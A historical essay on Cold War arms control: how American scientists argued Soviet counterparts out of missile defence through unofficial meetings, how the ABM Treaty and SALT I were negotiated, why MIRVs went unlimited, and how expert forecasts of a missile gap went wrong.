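Americans and Russians could not easily discuss each other's missiles at a conference with delegates from two dozen countries. From 1961 several Americans, including Donald Brennan, who had edited the *Daedalus* issue on arms control, tried to set up a smaller group. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, took over as chair in 1963 and got money from the Ford Foundation. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, secured the Academy's cooperation. The first meeting was informal and off the record. The American Academy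 of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's archive, dates it to 7–20 June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Meetings like these are now called unofficial dialogue, or track two, because the experts come from rival states but do not formally represent them. The Americans at the first meeting included Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, and Millionshchikov brought a general who was also a historian. Jeremy Stone, then a young American analyst, recalled in *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1995) that the group offered him a thousand dollars to present a paper because it had nothing on his subject.

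The Americans called their side of the project the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control, but the joint project was called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. The difference may have been partly due to language. The Russian word *kontrol* means checking or inspection, not regulation, so a literal translation of "arms control" sounded like a plan for foreigners to inspect Soviet weapons and leave them in place. Soviet diplomats had refused to discuss almost exactly such a plan at the Surprise Attack Conference of 1958.

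### "Completely crazy"

Jack Ruina had run ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and had spent years trying to build a good missile defence. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he explained why he lost hope of protecting cities. In the Battle of Britain, the defenders shot down about a tenth of the German bombers in each raid. That was enough, because at that rate only 35 of 100 bombers are left after ten raids, and no single raid can destroy a city. If 100 bombers carry hydrogen bombs, a defence that stops half of them still lets 50 through, and each can destroy a city.

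Missiles made defence harder. A convincing decoy weighed only a pound or two, so 200 pounds of payload could include a hundred or more, and the defending computers would have minutes to sort them from the warheads. Ruina and his colleagues later realised that a large Soviet rocket might carry thirty real warheads instead. Since the attacker could add warheads and decoys much more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors, each side would build more of both without becoming safer. City defences could also make a first strike more tempting, as Schelling's theory implied.

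Around 1961 or 1962 Ruina heard Wiesner suggest, half in jest, that the Americans tell the Soviets not to build a missile defence so that the United States wouldn't have to build one. Ruina took the suggestion seriously and wrote a four-page paper with two or three colleagues. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, was intrigued but thought the idea would go nowhere. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, liked it. The idea was tacit restraint, since a formal treaty seemed too remote. Ruina left for MIT in 1963 before anything came of it.

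In January 1964 Ruina went to a Pugwash conference in India with Carl Kaysen, who had just left the White House, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Ruina presented the case against missile defence to the Soviet delegation. It sounded so unreal to the Soviet scientists that they told him the interpreter must have made a mistake and asked him to write it down. He started on the paper that night, and Gell-Mann helped him with it in the morning. Ruina recalled that the Soviets read it and called the logic strange but intriguing.

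In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, a 1997 recording, Gell-Mann remembered a colder reception. At a lakeside breakfast, nobody spoke until they had finished their coffee. Millionshchikov then recalled Niels Bohr's remark that a correct theory in physics had to be crazy, and said that the paper amply met this requirement because it was "completely crazy". He said that people in Moscow asked him every day what Soviet science could do to protect them from American missiles, and that a government that refused to defend them would not get a single vote at the next election. The Americans tried not to laugh, and most of the other Soviet delegates seemed afraid to speak.

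That summer Gell-Mann attended a physics conference at Dubna, near Moscow. Millionshchikov, who had no obvious business there, searched the cafeteria until he found him. He reminded Gell-Mann of the paper and of what he had called it. Gell-Mann recalls in *Millionshchikov's message to me* that Millionshchikov then said, "Well, it's not so crazy," and went back to Moscow.

Between the meetings in India and Dubna, Millionshchikov had spent up to two weeks with Doty's group in Cambridge. The group went on meeting about once a year, and missile defence was always high on the agenda. Around 1966 or 1967 Lev Artsimovich, the physicist who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, gave a talk about dangerous new weapons and quietly included missile defences among them. Ruina took this as the first open acceptance of the argument against them, although he also thought Artsimovich unusually independent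 for a Soviet scientist.

The group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. Doty (1967) had sent Millionshchikov a proposed agenda on missile defence, parity and the danger that each side would misread the other. The Soviet side replaced it with its own, which the Americans accepted, and the talks also covered Vietnam and the spread of nuclear weapons. Ruina remembered the Russians telling the Americans several times that their message was getting through.

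By then the meetings had some official ties. The National Security Archive lists Kissinger as a White House consultant as well as a Harvard professor, and he became Nixon's national security adviser just over a year after the meeting. Some Soviet officials also attended. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer on the Soviet side, later joined his country's delegation at SALT I.

### How strong the evidence is

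American scientists very probably changed some Soviet scientists' minds. Gell-Mann told his story from memory 33 years later, and he was sometimes wrong about dates. (He put the Glassboro summit, where McNamara argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier, two years too early.) But Ruina independently remembered the same disbelief followed by gradual acceptance. Soviet scientists gave a similar account in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted a new missile defence. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* recounts that a committee of them wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, recalling that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such defences were futile. The committee had a political reason to write this, but its members are unlikely to have invented a story in which their senior colleagues learned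 from Americans.

It is much harder to show that the scientists then persuaded their government. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that they had influence in *Unarmed Forces*, a history of Soviet and Western scientists and activists, and Rani reviews his case in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. The scientists had personal and institutional ties to Brezhnev, to the premier and to the party's arms control commission. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their disagreement caught the leaders' attention. Another Soviet participant was a KGB agent who could have reported the discussions directly. But hardly any record survives of a scientist urging a Soviet leader to limit missile defences. Rani finds strong evidence that the talks changed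 participants' minds but weak evidence that they changed policy.

Evangelista found less in Soviet archives than he might have hoped, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994). He did find a draft memorandum that Millionshchikov wrote in September 1972 for the Academy's leaders. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) quotes the memorandum's claim that governments had examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in treaties. Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty, SALT I and four others.

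He was writing to the institution that sponsored his group, so he had every reason to make the trips sound worthwhile. The list also includes the Limited Test Ban Treaty, though the American Atomic Energy Commission had suggested its central idea in 1958. Pugwash's Western organisers could claim credit just as generously. Pugwash (1964) expressed "little doubt" that its discussions inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to let each side keep a minimum deterrent while it disarmed, and cited how closely those discussions resembled the diplomats' own. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because both groups were working on the same problem and reading much of the same material.

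Soviet leaders could also hear the argument from American officials. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised it over lunch with a Soviet diplomat on 16 January 1964, the same month as the conference in India. According to an account in Nazarkin (2021), Foster said both countries could do without a large missile defence and put the cost of the American one at $15–20 billion or more. The Soviet government was already building a system around Moscow and rejected the idea, on the principle that defence was moral and offence immoral. Without Pugwash, Soviet leaders would still have heard the American case, though from people they had more reason to distrust.

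The scientists could come back every year to make the case, answer objections, and explain why limits would benefit the Soviet Union, whereas American journals mostly discussed the benefits to the United States. Rani thinks this gave Soviet participants better reason to believe that the Americans meant what they said. However, some Soviet critics of missile defence had never attended Pugwash and reached the same view by thinking about the technology themselves and reading what Americans had published.

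### Missing strategists

American scientists had to do so much explaining partly because the Soviet Union had few people like Schelling or Wohlstetter. It had excellent weapons scientists and officers who studied nuclear war, but hardly any civilians whose job was to ask what the weapons were for. Soviet military planners in the 1960s still wanted to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming, so the worry that defences make a first strike tempting would not have seemed to them a strong objection.

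The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not open an institute for the study of the United States until December 1967, the month Doty's group met in Moscow. This was 21 years after Project RAND began and less than two years before the SALT negotiations started. The institute's staff, led by Georgi Arbatov, could follow American debates closely but could not see secret figures on Soviet missiles. Soviet civilians who doubted their generals' claims about missile defence had no numbers to check them with, whereas a RAND economist could tell an American general that his bombers would not survive.

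This secrecy extended to Soviet diplomats. *Cold Dawn*, the journalist John Newhouse's 1973 history of the SALT negotiations, describes an episode from the early talks. The American delegates had been discussing Soviet weapons across the table. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer, took one of them aside and told him there was no need to reveal such things to the civilians in the Soviet delegation. Ogarkov considered this information a matter for the military. The Americans evidently knew more about Soviet missiles than some of the Soviet officials negotiating limits on them.

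Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* concludes that in Cold War meetings the West influenced the East more than the reverse, which isn't surprising given how few Soviet strategists there were. The sealed seismic stations are a partial exception, but Rani found no sign that Pugwash produced the argument against missile defence, which the Americans brought with them.

The Soviet experts were few, but Evangelista points out that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for a president's attention. According to Lüscher, Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was partly responsible for the halt in Soviet nuclear testing in 1958. To make a case to the leadership, Millionshchikov had to get past fewer people than Ruina did in Washington, but he also had fewer colleagues to support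 him if the generals disagreed.

### Ideas and interests

Adler thinks that the ABM Treaty grew out of the ideas of American experts, whose theory first became American policy and then spread to the Soviet Union, with Pugwash relaying ideas between the two countries. In *Unarmed forces*, Evangelista places more emphasis on the Soviet scientists and the foreign contacts who encouraged them. He concludes that such networks were sometimes crucial because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and strengthened the moderates there.

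A simpler explanation is that Soviet leaders followed their own interests, which had changed. In 1963 the Soviet Union was still far behind in long-range missiles. Its leaders might well have wanted a missile defence, and would have suspected any American who asked them to give it up. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had roughly as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States. An agreement would confirm that equality, save money, and restrain an American defence programme that might turn out better than the Soviet one. Evangelista himself lists parity and the cost of the arms race among the other causes of cooperation.

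Soviet leaders may also have lost faith in the technology. If their engineers had told them that the Moscow system could not stop a serious attack, they gave up very little by agreeing to the treaty. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that many leaders were still optimistic, in which case the scientists' warnings would have mattered a great deal. That puts the chance that Pugwash changed the outcome at about a half at best, so Rani seems generous in calling the treaty a big win for unofficial dialogue.

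The treaty also did not depend on the trust that the meetings built. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that countries negotiate arms control agreements because they don't trust each other, and that success depends on their leaders' decisions. Rani found that Pugwash created real trust between scientists but probably little between officials.

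Parity doesn't explain everything either. It gave the Soviet government a reason to negotiate, but the talks could have covered offensive missiles alone. A leader who thinks that defence is moral and offence immoral will want to keep his defences and limit the other side's missiles. He will see a limit on defences as a gain only if he has some theory of how the other side will respond, or if his engineers tell him the defences don't work. Soviet officials did eventually use the American argument about stability, though perhaps only because the Americans wanted to hear it.

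The dates suggest that both ideas and interests mattered. Millionshchikov had softened by the summer of 1964, when the Soviet Union was still far behind in missiles, but his government did not agree to talks until 1968, when it had nearly caught up. His change of mind was not enough to move the government. But by 1968, several scientists whom the leaders respected had been discussing the American argument for four years, and could explain why the Americans wanted to limit defences and why the proposal was probably not a trick. This is a smaller role than Adler and Evangelista give them, but the surviving evidence doesn't support a much larger one.

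## The ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1964–1972

In January 1964, Soviet scientists in India heard Americans argue against missile defence and thought the interpreter had made a mistake. The argument was not American policy either, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to build a defence. In September 1967 Robert McNamara announced that the United States would build one, though he explained in the same speech why it could not stop a Soviet attack. Less than five years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed them almost no missile defences.

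### Why defences might make things worse

Herbert York had been the Pentagon's chief scientist under Eisenhower and Kennedy, and Jerome Wiesner had recently left the White House. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), an article for *Scientific American*, they explained why two American defences had failed. SAGE, a network of radars and computers begun in the early 1950s, was supposed to stop a mass bomber attack. By the time it was nearly ready, the Soviets had missiles that could destroy its few, unprotected control centres and let the bombers through. Nike-Zeus was supposed to protect 50 to 70 cities by shooting down warheads one at a time. Before the Army could deploy it, missile designers had invented decoys and rockets that carried several warheads, and the Pentagon gave it up. York and Wiesner argued that the designers of a defence begin the race "a lap behind" because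 they cannot start until they know what they have to stop.

Wiesner and York pointed out that an attacker could easily have ten missiles for every important target, so even a defense that stopped nine out of ten would not be enough. They also thought a Soviet weapons expert could have written almost the same article. This second claim was optimistic, given what Jack Ruina had heard in India that year.

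The arms controllers argued that a defence that fails could leave its owner worse off, beyond the money wasted. Suppose, for example, that countries A and B each want to be able to land 100 warheads on the other after suffering a first strike. Each expects to lose half its warheads in the strike, so each owns 200.

1. B builds 100 interceptors. With their radars they cost $10 million each, or $1 billion in all.
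2. A does not know how well the interceptors work, so it assumes that each will stop one warhead. It now needs 200 warheads to survive a first strike, and therefore 400 in total.
3. The 200 extra warheads cost A $3 million each, or $600 million.
4. War comes, B strikes first, and the interceptors work only half the time. They stop 50 of A's 200 surviving warheads, and 150 land on B. Without the defence, 100 would have landed.

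B has spent more than A and suffers more damage. But if extra warheads cost $6 million each, A would have to spend more than B to keep up and might not try. If A did not respond at all, B's interceptors would halve the damage. The 1967 *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, published by the Office of the Historian, denied that Soviet missile plans depended so directly on whether the United States built a defence. Nobody in Washington had good evidence about how Soviet planners made these decisions.

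### The arms controllers who wanted defences

Donald Brennan had edited the *Daedalus* issue on arms control, and Herman Kahn had written an essay for it. By the late 1960s both worked at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had helped to found, and both wanted missile defences. Brennan thought a government should care more about saving its own people than about being able to kill the enemy's. He wanted the two sides to limit offensive missiles and let defences grow. In the example, if A and B had agreed to stay at 200 warheads each, B's interceptors would have saved many lives, and A could have built its own. Kahn stressed that deterrence might fail because of an accident or a small attack, and that even a defence that let some missiles through could then save millions of people.

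The main difficulty with Brennan's plan was making the transition to strong defences safely. As Schelling's theory implied, striking first would look more attractive while the defences were still weak.

Albert Wohlstetter wanted to defend missile silos instead of cities, which followed from his work on bomber bases. One warhead can destroy a city, but a country with 1,000 missiles can lose hundreds and still retaliate. Wiesner and York had themselves called a hardened silo by far the simplest thing to defend. Such a defence would protect the American ability to retaliate without threatening the Soviet Union's. But Soviet planners might not believe this, because the same radars could later guide interceptors defending cities. People who accepted the theory of strategic stability could therefore disagree about whether to build a defence.

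### Five scientists and a president

McNamara began to doubt defences soon after he took office, when he asked what share of American bombers could get through Soviet air defences. The best estimates were 90–95%, although the Soviets had spent two and a half times as much on defence as the United States.

He told this story on 4 January 1967, when President Johnson met the Joint Chiefs, York, and all four men who had been the president's science adviser since Sputnik. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records the discussion. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed to protect 25 cities with a system called Nike-X, arguing that it would reduce deaths and make the Soviets less certain of success, and therefore more cautious in a crisis. McNamara said the official estimate was $13 billion, but he expected to spend $40 billion over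 ten years. A thin defence against China or an accidental launch would cost at least $4.2 billion. He thought the case for it was "marginal" and warned that once the country started building, it would be almost impossible to stop.

The scientists all opposed the large system. Wiesner said that both countries would overbuild in response to defences and that more people would die in a war. York expected each round of the arms race to put more American lives at risk. The scientists disagreed about the thin system. James Killian and Donald Hornig, Johnson's adviser, thought it might help in negotiations. George Kistiakowsky opposed it but suggested that the government might budget for the parts that took longest to build while diplomats tried to persuade the Soviets to stop.

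Six days later, Johnson announced something close to Kistiakowsky's suggestion. He asked Congress for money for a limited defence and said that it would be unnecessary if the Soviets agreed to curb the arms race. He had already discussed the question with McNamara and the Chiefs in December, so the idea may not have come from the scientists. They may mainly have made it easier for him to refuse the Chiefs. He told the scientists that he would decide with greater confidence because they had come.

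### Glassboro

In London in February 1967, before the two leaders met, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected to the American argument, asking the British "what kind of philosophy" was concerned with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". But the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) also records him saying that he fully understood how one side's defences could stimulate the other to build new offensive weapons. He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and thought that money saved on defences would just go into more missiles.

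American officials tended to attribute his objections to confusion. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's once-classified history of the period, ACDA (2025), suggests that he did not understand how defences could be destabilising. But it also quotes the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, describing the spiral clearly. Gromyko complained that the Americans were using "stability" as an excuse to preserve their lead. He had good reason to suspect this. Two weeks later Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, told his colleagues that a freeze would leave the United States clearly ahead in intercontinental missiles.

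Johnson and Kosygin met in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June. At lunch, McNamara explained how each side's weapons led the other to build more, and asked for limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* shows that the two sides largely talked past each other. Kosygin still thought the Americans wanted to limit only defences. Johnson corrected him and asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet experts. Kosygin answered that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

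In a State Department letter (1967) sent from Moscow that August, an American diplomat reported a conversation with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington. Dobrynin thought the large audience at lunch had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing in private. He also said that diplomats could not hold their own against opponents whose technical arguments they were unable to dispute. He clearly meant the Soviet military, and few Soviet civilians knew enough to help the diplomats answer its arguments.

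On 17 June, a week before Glassboro, China had tested a hydrogen bomb. With no date set for talks, the administration decided to build the thin defence, and McNamara gave China as the main reason. A proposal American officials drafted that September was still far from the terms of the eventual treaty. It would have allowed each country 1,000 anti-missile launchers.

### Halperin's agenda

The American government asked for talks without agreeing on what it wanted from them. In early 1967 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to limit offensive and defensive missiles and to verify the agreement using each country's own intelligence, mostly from satellites. It was also willing to discuss limits on MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The Joint Chiefs objected to any restriction on improving American missiles, and they distrusted verification without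 inspectors.

In the summer of 1968 the Soviet government finally agreed to talks, and the administration needed a proposal. Morton Halperin, Schelling's co-author, was by then a deputy assistant secretary of defense (Daalder and Destler, 2001, *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council*). He led the Pentagon's work on a plan to freeze the number of missile launchers on land and at sea, ban mobile land-based missiles and give both sides an equal number of anti-missile launchers. Satellites could count the other launchers but not mobile missiles, which was one reason for the ban. He left limits on MIRVs out of the plan.

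The Joint Chiefs accepted Halperin's plan, though they had not accepted the agency's. He had learned inside the Pentagon which clauses they would reject, and he knew enough about stability and verification to write a useful proposal without those clauses. But because of the compromise, the United States prepared for its first strategic arms talks with no plan to limit MIRVs, the technology most likely to undermine the talks. It first tested MIRVs in flight that August.

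On 20 August, the night before Washington and Moscow were due to announce the talks, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. Johnson called off the announcement, and Richard Nixon became president before the talks began.

### The Safeguard vote

Army engineers had started looking for sites for the thin defence near several large cities, and many residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In March 1969 Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved its first sites to the missile fields of Montana and North Dakota, where it would protect silos, as Wohlstetter wanted.

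In Senate hearings that spring, scientists who had privately advised presidents argued publicly against a president's programme. The critics, who included Killian, Kistiakowsky, York and Hans Bethe, said that the system relied on a few exposed radars and that the Soviets could overwhelm it cheaply. Bethe and Richard Garwin had published a widely read article on decoys the year before. York's "Military Technology and National Security" (*Scientific American*, 1969) argued more broadly that it was futile to seek technological solutions to a political problem.

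On the other side, Paul Nitze, Wohlstetter and former secretary of state Dean Acheson formed a committee to support the programme. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Nitze recalled that he did so partly to help Nixon negotiate limits on defences, since the Soviets would have little reason to give up theirs for nothing. The committee's young researchers included Paul Wolfowitz, who was deputy secretary of defense when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

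The two sides also disagreed about how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack. George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had worked for the arms control agency, told senators that about a quarter would probably survive even a large attack in the 1970s. Wohlstetter calculated about 5%. Part of the difference came from their assumptions about how well the silos would withstand a nearby explosion. A professional society for operations research later sided mostly with Wohlstetter on the calculations. Its findings didn't settle whether Safeguard would work, or whether it mattered how many Minuteman missiles survived when the submarines would survive too.

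On 6 August an amendment to stop Safeguard tied at 50–50, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote against it. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) connects the Senate revolt to the backlash against the Vietnam War as well as to the system's cost and doubtful technology. The scientists gave senators respectable technical reasons to oppose Safeguard, but half the Senate probably would not have listened in 1960. The close vote also affected the negotiations by showing Nixon how hard it would be to get money for more weapons if the talks failed.

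### The delegation and the private channel

The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and then alternated between Vienna and Helsinki. The American delegation had far more experience than the 1958 Geneva delegation, which had prepared at four months' notice.

| Delegate | Earlier experience | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Gerard Smith | 1958 working group on surprise attack, then early support for the hotline | Head of the delegation and of the arms control agency |
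| Paul Nitze | McNamara's Pentagon | Represented the defense secretary |
| Harold Brown | Physicist at Livermore, then head of Pentagon research | Advised on weapons technology |
| Raymond Garthoff | RAND, then arms control work at the CIA and State Department | Executive officer and senior adviser |
| Llewellyn Thompson | Ambassador to Moscow | Advised on the Soviet government |
| Royal Allison | Air Force general | Represented the Joint Chiefs |

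The experts' knowledge probably mattered most in the rules on radar. A country could build interceptors in factories and hide them in warehouses, but a large missile-tracking radar takes years to build and is easy to see from a satellite. If the treaty restricted such radars, a government that wanted to defend the whole country would have to start breaking it years before the defence was ready. The two sides also needed to tell a defence radar from one that only gave warning or tracked satellites.

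Nitze worked on this with Aleksandr Shchukin, the Soviet radio engineer who had attended Paul Doty's meeting in 1967. The negotiators eventually used a simple measure of a radar's strength, its average power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres. With some exceptions, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar, the most capable type, if this product exceeded three million. A radar with an average power of 100,000 watts and an antenna of 30 square metres would be exactly at the limit. Diplomats without technical advisers would have struggled to write such a rule, or to notice what a treaty without it would allow.

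The delegates had much less control over the main bargain. The Soviets wanted a treaty on defences alone, while Nixon wanted to stop the growth of Soviet offensive missiles. By the end of 1970 the talks had stalled. Cameron thinks the White House, with little progress to show on Vietnam or China, badly needed a success. From January 1971 Henry Kissinger negotiated secretly with Dobrynin, and on 20 May the two governments announced that they would conclude a treaty on defences together with some limits on offensive weapons. Smith, who was supposed to be leading the negotiations, learned about the deal only shortly before the announcement.

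Kissinger was an expert too. He had sat on the board of the *Daedalus* issue and attended Doty's meetings. But he negotiated with Dobrynin privately, without technical specialists, and let him think that submarine missiles might stay outside the freeze. The Americans spent much of the following year getting them back in, and accepted a high ceiling on the Soviet ones. In May 1972 Kissinger settled the last points in Moscow while most of the delegation waited in Helsinki. The private channel broke a deadlock that Smith had no authority to break, but it would probably have worked at least as well if Kissinger had consulted him.

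### What the agreements limited

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements on 26 May 1972.

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors, in total | 200 | 200 |
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, if older launchers were dismantled | 710 | 950 |

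Cameron gives the American land-based total as 1,056. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defence sites, one to protect its capital and the other to protect a field of missile silos. The treaty had no end date, but either country could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Each country would verify the agreements with its own satellites and other equipment, as the arms control agency had proposed in 1967, and promised not to interfere with the other's.

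The interim agreement allowed the Soviets about 650 more missile launchers than the United States, which angered Senator Henry Jackson and other critics. But it did not count bombers or warheads, and the United States had more of both. In *Daedalus* in 1991, Doty called the ABM Treaty the archetype of arms control theory because it served all three of the theory's original aims. He thought the limits on offensive missiles belonged to a different tradition, which assumed that fewer weapons would generally be safer.

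### The missing limit on MIRVs

MIRVs were a cheap way to overwhelm a missile defence, but they were also a good way to attack silos. Suppose that two countries have 1,000 missiles each and that one warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all of them destroys about 700 silos and has no missiles left, while its victim has about 300. If each missile carries three, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing 667 missiles. It destroys about 910 silos and keeps 333 missiles with 999 warheads, while its victim has about 90 missiles with 270 warheads. The victim's submarines would survive, but each side would have more reason to worry about its silos in a crisis.

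American arms controllers knew this before the talks began. In 1969 the arms control agency proposed a freeze called "Stop Where We Are", which would also have stopped MIRV tests. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* lists Smith, Halperin and Kissinger at a meeting on the proposal. A ban on flight tests was attractive because each side could watch the other's tests from a distance. Once testing was over, satellite images could show a silo but not how many warheads were inside the missile.

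Nixon let the MIRV tests continue. In Vienna in 1970, his negotiators offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs but required inspectors on Soviet soil, which they knew Moscow had always refused. Soviet negotiators offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested any MIRVs and wanted to catch up. The United States deployed its first MIRVs that June.

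The ABM Treaty removed the best reason for having MIRVs, but by then the Pentagon had other uses for the extra warheads, and Nixon needed its support to get the agreements through the Senate. Cameron also argues that American leaders wanted a technological lead to convince their allies that the United States would still defend them. The United States expected to have about 3,200 MIRV warheads by 1977. The lead helped American diplomacy, though reassuring West Germany probably did not require that many warheads.

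The American lead did not last, because the Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and its larger rockets could carry more of them. By the end of the decade, Nitze and others were warning that a Soviet first strike could destroy most American silos. The two countries signed SALT II in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. The treaty would have allowed each side a combined total of up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the implications of MIRVs in 1969 and 1970. Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators were arguing about the number of weapons while technology made a first strike more feasible.

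### After 1972

A protocol signed in 1974 halved the ABM limits to one site and 100 interceptors for each country. The Soviets kept their system around Moscow. The Americans completed Safeguard in North Dakota, but the House of Representatives voted to close it in October 1975, a day after it became fully operational.

The treaty lasted for thirty years, through President Reagan's plans for defences in space and the collapse of the Soviet Union. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw, mainly because he wanted a defence against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. START II had never come into force, so Russia may have lost little by abandoning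 it, but its response was close to what Wiesner and York would have expected.

Limits on offensive weapons lasted longer. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty could be extended only once, and when the extension ended on 5 February 2026, the two countries lost the last binding limits on their long-range nuclear forces. Sokov counts only about five years of negotiations between 1992 and 2025, compared with all but about five years from 1969 to 1991.

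## Where the experts were wrong or drove the arms race

Paul Nitze negotiated the ABM Treaty's limits on radar. Fifteen years earlier, he had helped persuade many Americans that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy the US bomber force, but the Soviet Union turned out to have hardly any missiles that could do it. Other experts gave bad advice about how to fight a nuclear war and about bombing North Vietnam. The historian Benjamin Wilson argues that the arms controllers ended up serving the arms race they claimed to restrain.

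### The missile gap

In 1957 Eisenhower asked a panel of outside experts to help him decide whether to spend more than $30 billion on shelters against nuclear attack. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired the boards of RAND and the Ford Foundation, led the panel until he fell ill and William Foster and the industrialist Robert Sprague took over. Jerome Wiesner sat on the steering committee, Albert Wohlstetter briefed the members on the bombers, and Nitze wrote much of the final report. The panel soon decided that protecting the bombers was more urgent than building shelters.

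The panel reported on 7 November, the day Eisenhower told the country that James Killian would be his science adviser. It warned that by 1959 the Soviets might have intercontinental missiles that would leave Strategic Air Command "almost completely vulnerable." It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it for shelters, and wanted the Air Force to plan for 600 intercontinental missiles instead of 80. Nitze had feared a Soviet surprise attack for years. In a 1950 policy paper, he warned that the Soviets "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth" once they had enough atomic weapons (quoted in Wilson 2025, *Strange Stability*).

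Eisenhower thought the panel was exaggerating and rejected most of its programme, but the warning leaked to the newspapers within weeks. Officials estimated at the time that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, after a year of satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers. Even that was probably too high, since the main base at Plesetsk had four launchers.

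The difference determined how many bombers would survive to retaliate. If the bombers were on 50 bases and each Soviet missile had an even chance of destroying its target, the Soviets could expect to destroy about 44 bases with 150 missiles, three for each base. With ten missiles they could expect to destroy five, and the bombers on the other 45 would retaliate.

The forecasts failed mainly because the analysts had little evidence. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union before flights over it stopped in May 1960. The analysts therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Soviet leaders would want that many. But the first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, was a huge rocket that took hours to prepare and needed an enormous launch site. The leaders ordered only a few, waited for a better design, and in the meantime built shorter-range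 missiles that could reach Western Europe. Khrushchev hid how few intercontinental missiles they had by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new American missiles, produced the highest estimates. Matias (2026) cites a review of Wilson's book in which Commander Michael Axel argues that policymakers depend heavily on speculative forecasts when a weapon is rarely in use, and the missile gap is a good example of this.

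Some of the experts also helped expose the error. Killian had pressed Eisenhower to develop the U-2 and supported the first spy satellites, which settled the question for far less money than 600 missiles would have cost.

Some of what the government did in these years made sense whatever the Soviets were building. It put up early-warning radars, sped up the Polaris submarine program and kept a third of the bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. But it also sent 105 Thor and Jupiter missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey. These stood above ground and took time to fuel, so they were the kind of exposed weapon Wohlstetter had warned about. Khrushchev demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Talk of a missile gap also made it harder for Kennedy to settle for fewer than 1,000 Minutemen.

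In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, exposed Khrushchev's bluff by announcing that the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year, and many historians think he did so partly to make up the difference.

### Sparing the cities

The experts also struggled to decide what nuclear weapons were for if each side could destroy the other. Wilson recounts that in 1954 the Princeton political scientist William Kaufmann criticised the official policy of massive retaliation, which seemed to threaten Moscow with hydrogen bombs in response to a local war. Kaufmann doubted that anyone would believe the threat once the Soviets could destroy New York in return. He wanted the United States to be able to reply to each attack at its own level, borrowing from criminology the rule that the punishment should fit the crime.

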